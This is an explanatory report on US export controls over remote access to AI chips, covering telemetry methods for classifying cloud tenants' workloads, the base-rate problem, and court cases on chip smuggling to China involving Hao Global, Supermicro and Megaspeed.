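BIS exempts commercial recommender systems from the licence requirement. This exemption could be valuable to a company such as ByteDance, since TikTok's feed is one of the best-known recommender systems. However, ByteDance also develops chatbots and video generators, which can run on the same chips. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore needs evidence of what its tenant is running.

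### The five countries

The other main part of the rule applies regardless of what the exporter knows about tenants. Anyone who ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence because of the destination, even if the buyer is a local hospital. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

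The new requirement is uneven because it exempts companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent. According to Stan, the exemption depends on monthly reports. An American cloud company can keep installing Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. BIS can defend this by saying that it has more power over American companies and can inspect their records more easily, but the competitor will still see it as a commercial advantage for its rivals.

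The worldwide rule on remote access also applies to American owners. If the American company's Malaysian data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese tenant, the company needs a licence, just as the operator in Porto would.

The November rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from certain designers is harmless, and it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Unlike that worldwide scheme, the November rule lets most of Europe buy chips without a licence and focuses on a few destinations and one kind of tenant.

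### Regulating the chip to control the service

BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips because its authority over them is well established. Requiring a licence for the rental service itself would have been simpler, but BIS had said for 17 years that such services were not exports, and it is disputed how much power Congress has given BIS over them. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes "what many perceive to be a gap in BIS's authorities". Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the agency's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

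A practical advantage of this approach is that it applies abroad. An American law on cloud services would not cover an operator in Porto with no American owners or staff, but the operator's H100s remain subject to the EAR.

The approach is weaker where nobody exports or transfers anything. If the Porto operator started renting 1,000 chips to the games company's subsidiary in early 2026, the chips had arrived and the use had begun before section 744.24 existed. Continuing the same service involves no new export and no change of use. This may be why BIS threatens such operators with restrictions on future chips instead of declaring that they will be in violation.

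BIS presents the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", but it also asserts that some past arrangements had legal problems regardless of the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about deployments that Chinese-headquartered companies access remotely "significant but contestable". A great deal of money could depend on who is right. Under the existing headquarters test for chip sales, BIS could argue that an operator who bought chips to serve a single Chinese tenant, under a contract covering the chips' whole useful life, was really acquiring them for that tenant. The operator could answer that it owned and ran the machines, that the tenant bought a service, and that BIS had twice advised that such a service was not an export.

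The operator's answer seems stronger for an ordinary cloud company with many tenants than for a data centre built to one Chinese company's specifications. Even if BIS never tests its argument in court, the possibility of an investigation could make banks and suppliers wary of operators that had Chinese tenants before the rule.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of authority by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026. Two Republican senators, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, support the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access*. The Senate still has to pass the bill and the president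 has to sign it. On December 4, *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), still listed it among the legislation to come.

The Act's biggest addition would concern data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 does not prevent this, because the chips stay in the country and so are not exported. Unless some other restriction applied, a Shanghai company could have its California subsidiary fill a data centre with H100s, then run them from Shanghai. The Act would let BIS require a licence for this remote access.

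BIS could also regulate existing services directly and penalise an operator for continuing them, without having to find an export or a change of use. And it could write rules for customers who use less than 12 million TPP but whose work is more dangerous, such as a weapons laboratory that needs 100 chips for a month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that implementing the Act would require providers to do more KYC checks. Providers might then have to do much of the work that the stalled 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have required.

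The main objection is that the Act's definitions are too broad for the problem. Most American products and software are subject to the EAR, even if they need no licence for most destinations. Read literally, the power to regulate remote access to such items could cover a French accountant who logs in to American bookkeeping software. BIS's earlier opinions on hosted software had left such cases unregulated, and many American companies designed their products on that assumption.

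The Act would only give BIS the power to require licences, and BIS would have to write further rules before an accountant needed one. Companies would still depend on the restraint of whoever runs BIS. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the Act to advanced chips above a certain volume, but such a limit can become outdated within a few years, as the limits on supercomputers did in the 1990s, and an agency can revise a number faster than Congress can. A reasonable compromise would be for the Act to name the types of item it covers and let BIS set the thresholds.

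### Supporters, operators and governments

Supporters of controlling remote access argue that controls on shipments alone are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted organisations that want to get around limits on physical exports. If a company can train the same model in Norway that it would have trained in Shenzhen, stopping the chips at the Chinese border achieves little. Supporters of the rule can also point out that BIS has not banned remote access, since a company below the limit needs no licence and one above it can apply.

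The policy is less consistent with the licences for sales to China. BIS has approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent, which could install them in its own data centres, but under the new rule a European operator must apply for a licence to rent Tencent 760 chips. BIS could probably inspect the European operator's sites more easily than Tencent's sites in China.

The immediate problem for data-centre operators is financial. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused related loans. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according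 to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts issuing licences, so the figure measures disruption more than permanent loss.

Losing a tenant can threaten an operator's survival. A company that gets 73% of its revenue from one Chinese customer, as Nscale did in 2025, cannot easily replace that customer in 90 days. It could apply for a licence, rent the customer fewer than 760 H100s, or find other tenants. High demand for AI computing should help, but a new tenant may want a different location or pay less. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. A real separation would make such tenants easier to monitor, but an operator could also cut the links between its sites mainly to keep each one below the limit.

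According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may train more of their models in China and run them overseas. That would be consistent with the limit's uneven effect on training and running models. Training in China would increase the companies' demand for Chinese processors. It would also increase their demand for smuggled processors unless Beijing lets in more of the licensed H200s.

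China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The two governments have already traded suspensions of other export controls, including the 50% affiliates rule, so they could also negotiate over the remote-access rule.

The five newly listed countries have less leverage. Malaysia announced its own permit requirement for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, but BIS still listed it. Data-centre companies in the five countries now need American approval to expand, although many of them may never have rented a chip to a Chinese customer. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system. To avoid these penalties, governments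 will have to find out who is renting the chips on their territory.

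## Inferring purpose from how computing is used

A data-centre operator can learn a good deal about a tenant's work without reading any of its data. Suppose the Hangzhou games company's Lisbon subsidiary gets a licence to rent 1,000 of the H100s near Porto for 90 days, and says it will use them to generate scenery for its games. The operator can see how many chips are running, how heavily they are used and how much data they exchange, even though it can't read the subsidiary's code. It can then check whether this activity is consistent with generating scenery.

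### What an operator can measure

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud companies record about their customers' work, based partly on six interviews with large and small providers.

| Source | What the operator learns | Do providers already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| The cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes |
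| Each machine | How busy the chips' processing cores and memory are | Some do |
| The customer's files | Code, training data, settings | No, by design |

Providers collect the technical readings to bill customers and keep the machines healthy. From the billing records alone, the operator can work out the most computing a customer could have done:

**Upper limit = 1,000 chips × 989.4 × 10¹² × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations**

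If the chips' own readings show that they averaged 40% of peak speed, the estimate falls to about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting". Even the upper limit is less than half of what training GPT-4 probably took, so the operator can rule out a run of that size from the invoice. The operator could still rule it out if the subsidiary used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed.

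### How training differs from serving a finished model

To train a language model, the chips run a batch of text through it and compare its predictions with the real text. They then work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. To serve a finished model, they only need to run it forwards. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. So for the same amount of text:

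**Training = 1 forward pass + 2 for the backward pass = 3 times the computation of serving**

Large training runs also follow a recognisable pattern, in which thousands of chips work in step and exchange results at regular intervals. Heim and colleagues expected the largest runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with little internet traffic. The chips that run a chatbot, by contrast, are busiest when its users are awake. They work in smaller groups on separate questions, and requests and answers pass over the internet all day.

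If the subsidiary's 125 servers drew a constant 1.25 megawatts and exchanged regular bursts of data, the operator might suspect that the subsidiary was training a model. The traffic would be better evidence than the power draw, since generating scenery in bulk could also keep the chips busy all night.

Some other differences between training a model and serving it are less reliable. Developers once trained models at higher numerical precision than they used for serving, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against relying on this, because some large models have been trained at 8 bits. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, also makes training look more like serving, because the model spends much of its training time generating answers, as it would for customers.

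Even a perfect test for training would do little to distinguish civil from military purposes. A company that trains a speech-recognition model for call centres uses its chips in the same way as an agency that trains one for intercepted telephone calls. Much military work involves no training, because an army can run a trained model on a few machines. Such a test is therefore more useful to a government that wants to slow the training of large models in China than to one that wants to keep chips away from weapons designers.

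### How accurate the classifiers are

Researchers first developed these methods to run data centres more efficiently. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published labelled records of jobs on an MIT computing cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, so that others could write programs to classify the jobs. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on these records of more than 3,000 jobs reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs.

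The researchers doubted that a commercial cloud would get the same result, because they had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, while real customers use all sorts of software. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a provider had to report suspicious customers to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable classification that protects customers' privacy as an unsolved problem.

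Three studies from 2026 provide stronger evidence. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around a chip's power cable and measured the current about 10 million times a second. Kimpson, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared.

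| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, on one H200 | 97% accuracy at separating training, serving and non-AI work, on language models the classifier had not seen |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one small language model and some non-AI work, on one H200 | Flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training |

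The classifiers were less accurate when someone tried to hide the training. Rahman and Tajdari invented a series of disguises and tested their classifier on kinds it had not seen. It was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 43% on the hardest disguise, which was designed by someone who knew how the classifier worked. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier also did much worse on one kind of disguise than on the others, until they added a rule for that case. A cloud company could therefore trust these classifiers more for ordinary customers than for those determined to hide their training.

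Disguised training is probably easier for the operator to detect when it uses more chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, because the traffic between them gave it more evidence. However, their largest machines had only eight chips. These studies don't show how well the classifiers would work on all 4,000 chips near Porto.

Whether the readings can be trusted also depends on whom the test is meant to catch. An operator watching a tenant takes the readings itself and can trust them. But a government that suspects the operator needs readings that the operator can't change, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that current chips supply few of those. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor avoids the problem because an auditor can own it. But the auditor needs access to the building and would probably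 have to keep monitoring the hardware on site.

A sensor on one chip can pick up much more than a building's electricity meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Gargiulo and Kulp separated training from non-AI work by power alone, but their recordings were detailed enough to show each update of the model's weights as a brief drop in power within a few seconds of data. A meter that shows only a steady load of 1.25 megawatts would miss these drops.

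In Kimpson's method, an inspector records the current during permitted work, and the monitor later raises an alarm when the current stops resembling the recording. The method therefore needs no examples of forbidden work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. However, it can miss training if the recording is incomplete or falsified.

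It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which sounds like very little. But if every chip near Porto had its own monitor with the same error rate, the operator would get:

**4,000 chips × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 ≈ 10,900 false alarms a day**

One alarm is too few to estimate the rate with any confidence, and a sensible system would wait until many chips raised the alarm together. Still, a test that works well on one chip needs a much lower error rate to be usable on thousands.

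### Linking accounts that share one project

An operator that measures each account separately can miss a project spread across several accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* recommends assuming that cloud customers who appear unrelated may all be working for one organisation.

A provider's own records can show that accounts share a payment card, a device or an IP address, which was one of the clues that led Anthropic to the three Chinese companies. Network traffic can be stronger evidence for large jobs. Heim and colleagues note that machines that exchange data with each other are probably working on the same task, even if the operator can't tell what the task is.

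If two supposedly unrelated companies each rent 400 H100s near Porto, and their machines exchange large amounts of data at the same regular intervals, they are probably running one job on 800 chips. If both have Chinese parent companies, the operator should count them together, which would put them above the licence limit of about 758 chips. But it should ask them for an explanation first, because two universities might have a joint project, and unrelated customers of one reseller might pay from the same bank account.

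Linking accounts at different providers is harder because no provider can see the others' records. Heim and colleagues suggest recording how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computing it has used. A developer that trained a model in stages at three providers might stay under each one's limit on total use, but it would still need a large cluster at each, which the provider could notice.

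According to Rahman and Tajdari, Seferis and Fist argue in a 2025 paper that training split between providers can be detected if each provider can reliably classify the work on its own chips. That condition may be hard to meet, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classification becomes less accurate when developers spread training across providers.

### Recommender or language model?

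The licence rule for remote computing gives operators a practical reason to classify their tenants' work, because BIS exempts commercial recommender systems. The European arm of a Shanghai retailer can rent 2,000 H100s near Porto to recommend products without a licence, but it needs one to run a chatbot. Distinguishing training from serving does not help operators apply this exemption, because the retailer may train its recommender without a licence but would need one to serve a language model.

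The operator could look at how much memory the retailer uses and how much arithmetic it does. A traditional recommender keeps a long table of numbers describing every shopper and product, and looks up a few rows for each visitor. This takes a lot of memory but fairly little arithmetic. Training a language model involves far more arithmetic, which keeps the processing cores busy. Running a trained language model for users is harder to distinguish from a recommender because it also depends heavily on memory.

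The timing and volume of data entering and leaving a cluster also give clues to its purpose, and the operator can see both without reading the data. A recommender has to choose products in the fraction of a second before a page loads, and its answer is a short list. A chatbot writes its answer piece by piece, often over several seconds.

Ordinary business records may be better evidence than any of these readings. Suppose the retailer's websites load 50,000 pages a second at peak, and one H100 can choose products for 500 pages a second. The retailer would need about 100 chips to serve its shoppers. It might need many more to train the recommender, but it should be able to explain how it uses the other 1,900.

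The technical differences between recommenders and language models are also shrinking. Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have both described recommenders that work much like language models but predict a user's next action instead of the next word. Sensor data might not distinguish these recommenders from language models. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did not include any recommenders, so their 97% accuracy may not apply here.

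Kimpson's approach might suit the retailer better, because the retailer has a reason to cooperate. The operator could take readings while the recommender runs and investigate if they later changed. It would need new readings whenever the retailer made a big change to its software. The operator could also ask the retailer to keep the recommender on its own machines, which would make any chatbot easier to notice.

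### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when few customers are guilty. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, of whom 10 are using its chips illicitly. It has a test that catches 99% of illicit customers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones:

**Illicit customers flagged = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9**

**Innocent customers flagged = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000**

The company would have to investigate about 1,010 customers to find 10, so about 99% of its suspects would be innocent.

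A compute threshold changes the result by removing most customers before the test. Suppose only 200 customers meet the threshold, including all 10 illicit ones. The table uses an assumed cost of $50,000 for each thorough investigation.

| | Test every customer | Test only those above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Customers tested | 100,000 | 200 |
| Illicit customers flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Innocent customers flagged | about 1,000 | 1.9 |
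| Chance that a flagged customer is illicit | about 1% | about 84% |
| Cost of investigating everyone flagged | about $50 million | about $600,000 |

The test is as accurate as before, but its results are now worth acting on. This could also matter legally, because the EAR counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge. A flag that is right once in a hundred times presumably falls short of that standard, while one that is right 84% of the time could well meet it.

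The threshold only helps with customers who need a lot of computing. If five of the ten illicit customers stayed below it, the company would not test them, however good its classifier was. A weapons laboratory that needed 100 chips for a month could easily be one of those five.

Testing customers repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company ran a test with a 1% false-alarm rate once a day for 100 days, and each result were independent, an innocent customer would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real errors are not independent, since an unusual but harmless program might set off the test every day or never. Published error rates usually describe a short recording or a single job. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work, which does not mean that it would flag 3% of a company's customers.

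The 99% test is hypothetical, because no published classifier detects illicit use. Existing classifiers detect training, which is usually legal. Suppose all 10 illicit customers above the threshold are training models, and so are 120 of the 190 innocent ones. A perfect training detector would flag all 130, and only one in 13 would be illicit. To find the 10, the company would still have to check who owned the flagged customers and what they had said about their plans.

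Classifiers are more useful for checking what a customer has declared. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers identify their large customers, ask them what they intend to run, compare the answers with automated classifications and investigate unclear results. Under this scheme, a customer that says it is training a model and does so raises no concern. The operator near Porto would need to question the games company's subsidiary only if the subsidiary's scenery generator started to look like a training run.

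The company also has to choose how sensitive the test should be. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms in order to miss less of it, while a cloud provider would prefer not to bother legitimate customers. If the provider runs the test and the government relies on the result, they are likely to disagree about how sensitive to make it.

### Confidentiality

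An operator could answer many of these questions by reading the customer's code and data. But cloud companies generally promise not to, unless the customer agrees, the law compels them, or they must do so to keep the cluster running. A hospital could hardly put patient records on a machine whose owner might look through them, and a drug company would worry about exposing its research.

Telemetry reveals much less. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "content-agnostic", since a chip's temperature doesn't reveal anything about a patient. But the readings can reveal business secrets, such as when a company began a large training run. Finer measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to work out the design and weights of AI models, so a sensor installed for inspections could also help someone steal a model.

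To protect customers, a provider could keep only aggregate figures, such as each large customer's chip-hours and average power use, and tell the government only who had crossed the threshold. This would cost little, because providers already need most of the figures for billing. But a classifier needs the second-by-second readings, so the provider would have to run any tests before deleting them and keep only the results.

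Confidential computing, which hides a customer's work from the provider, usually hinders these checks, although the provider can still count the chips and measure their power use. Customers can also use it to prove what program they ran, because the hardware signs a statement about the program that the provider or a regulator can verify without seeing the data. The Shanghai retailer could use such a statement to show that its 2,000 chips had run only an approved recommender.

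Somebody would still have to inspect the recommender once and approve each new version. The signature would also give no information about any other chips the retailer had rented. In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use and encouraged providers and AI developers to develop them.

As a third option, an outside auditor could see the detailed readings but report only whether the work matched the customer's declaration. The customer's secrets would then stay with one firm that had promised to protect them. The auditor could install its own sensor, as Gargiulo and Kulp propose, so that it would not have to trust the operator's figures.

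An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason not to find problems. BIS could require auditors to have no financial stake in the result, as it does for the laboratories that test H200s bound for China. If it also required auditors to be American, like those laboratories, a Portuguese operator might be less willing to let them attach sensors to its servers.

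## How chips reached restricted buyers despite the checks

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 without saying who made it. That is consistent with Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips, published in April 2026, which has a 90% range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Epoch AI also measures the same smuggling by computing power, at 660,000 H100-equivalents. This figure is higher than the chip count because many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100.

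### Estimating what nobody recorded

Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. For the supply end, it listed court cases and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, went missing or to China. It then reduced the figure, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. Finally, it allowed for schemes that nobody has discovered:

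**Total smuggled = amount that reached China in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light**

Epoch AI estimated that between 10% and 80% of chip smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25%. If the known cases actually delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Nobody can measure the detection rate directly, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

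To estimate the total from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of illicit sellers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the supply end.

Other researchers have produced similar figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely cited estimate, which covered only 2024. CNAS (2025) described it as a range of possible outcomes extrapolated from known cases. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later extended the estimate to 2025.

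| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.0 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its method for the Chinese end from the CNAS model, so an error in that model could affect all three.

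Cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about 89% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. No court has ruled on whether Megaspeed smuggled anything, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the company's missing chips reached China.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. Their share is smaller if the total includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that larger total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 24% of it. None of these smuggling estimates includes the dies that TSMC made for Huawei's supposed front company.

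### A shell company in Texas

The first person convicted in an American case about diverted AI chips was Alan Hao Hsu, who owned a company near Houston called Hao Global. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Over about seven months, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that reached China, based on the plea deal.

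The shipping papers falsely described both the goods and their recipients. Hao Global's funding was also suspicious, since the company had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, quoted US attorney Nicholas Ganjei as saying the company "had virtually no assets or resources".

Hao Global was an American company, so neither the headquarters test nor the affiliates rule would have stopped it from buying chips inside the United States. A supplier could still have asked how a company without assets could afford the chips, and a bank could have asked why a Chinese logistics business was paying for them. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what the suppliers asked, or what first led investigators to Hsu.

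Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation. They allege that intermediaries bought chips by claiming the customers were in the United States or in countries for which no licence was needed. Federal authorities detained some of the equipment, so at least one check worked. One of the men, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, allegedly discussed what false story might get it released.

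### The Supermicro servers

The largest American case concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says they bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 through a South-East Asian company, "Company-1", which declared itself the end user. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China, including at least $510 million of them within a few weeks in spring 2025.

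Supermicro's compliance team held back shipments to Company-1 and began audits as its orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. The indictment also describes a "friendly" auditor and false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space.

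When Supermicro audited a warehouse in August 2025, the auditors allegedly saw non-working replicas. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Cameras recorded the preparations. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say that it fooled the officers.

A false lease would have been easier to spot with a calculation of the power the servers needed. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At eight chips and at least 10 kilowatts per server:

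**80,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts = 100 megawatts**

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the buyer was OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Thailand's data centres have a total capacity of only a few hundred megawatts, so the little-known company would have needed a large share of it. The seller could have checked this with the landlord or the electricity company without relying on the buyer's papers.

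Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The four counts were conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Sun's plea makes it hard to deny that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw did or knew.

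Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Its chief executive says the defendants deceived the company too. Supermicro had broken export rules before, in a case involving Iran (Gerut, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips*, 2026).

### Convictions and charges

Most of the other American cases are still only accusations. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles for allegedly smuggling servers. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) values the servers at more than $300 million. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) names him as Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer and dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024, the last of them about two years before the arrest. Prosecutors say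 the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026).

In Florida, prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese citizens with conspiring to export Nvidia chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another case, in which three people are accused of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California seller to send to China through Thailand.

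| Defendants | What they admitted or what prosecutors allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | Exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Sun | Conspiring to divert Supermicro servers, and obstruction | Pleaded guilty, October 2026 |
| Liaw | Conspiring in the same scheme | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
| Chang | Conspiring in the same scheme | Charged March 2026, when he was a fugitive |
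| Two men in the Hao Global investigation | Conspiring to smuggle chips or break export rules | Arrested November 28 and December 3, 2025 |
| Four people in Florida | Conspiring to export chips to China | Charged November 2025 |
| Three people in the Thailand case | Conspiring to smuggle chips to China | Charged March 2026 |
| Lui | Smuggling more than $300 million of servers | Arrested October 2026 |

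In February 2025, Singaporean authorities raided more than 20 locations, arrested nine people and charged three of them with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling (Lim, 2025). The government believed that the servers had gone to Malaysia. A few days later, Fortune (2025) quoted a minister, K. Shanmugam, as saying that officials did "not know for certain" whether the servers had stayed there. Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help because its officials could not follow the goods across the border.

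A fraud charge concerns what the buyers told their suppliers, so prosecutors may be able to prove it without finding the servers. OECD's *Singapore Seizes Luxury Home in AI Chip Smuggling Probe* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that police have since seized a $42 million house and that several people and firms face charges of fraud and money laundering. Singapore also accuses the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald.

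### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, bought more chips than any of the companies in those cases. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), quoting CNN, traces the company to an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner, which customers could take as a sign of approval.

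Megaspeed declared that its business was renting out computing in South-East Asia. It did rent chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal for a Singaporean company before the November 2026 rule.

Whether Megaspeed was really Singaporean is less clear. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors lived in China. If BIS had concluded that the company's real headquarters was in China, each sale would have needed a licence.

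US officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending some of the chips to China, which the company categorically denies. By October 2025, the United States and Singapore were investigating the company, Chen reported in *Singapore's Megaspeed faces US and local probes over alleged Nvidia chip diversion*.

### Nvidia's inspections

Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators that Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

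Megaspeed continued to receive chips after Nvidia's 2025 ban. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says Malaysian trade records show that the company imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. Customers had begun to receive GB300 systems only that summer, so these chips were probably not left over from old orders. A server maker or reseller could have supplied them without Nvidia selling to Megaspeed directly. In that case, either the ban did not apply to Nvidia's partners or they learned of it too late.

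Late in 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed's stock. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000, more than a third of the total. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia told officials Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through partners than it actually had.

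Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". Their account could be true, since a company waiting for data-centre space might keep new chips in storage. But storing 50,000 chips that lose value every year would be expensive, and Nvidia has not published a count that outsiders could check.

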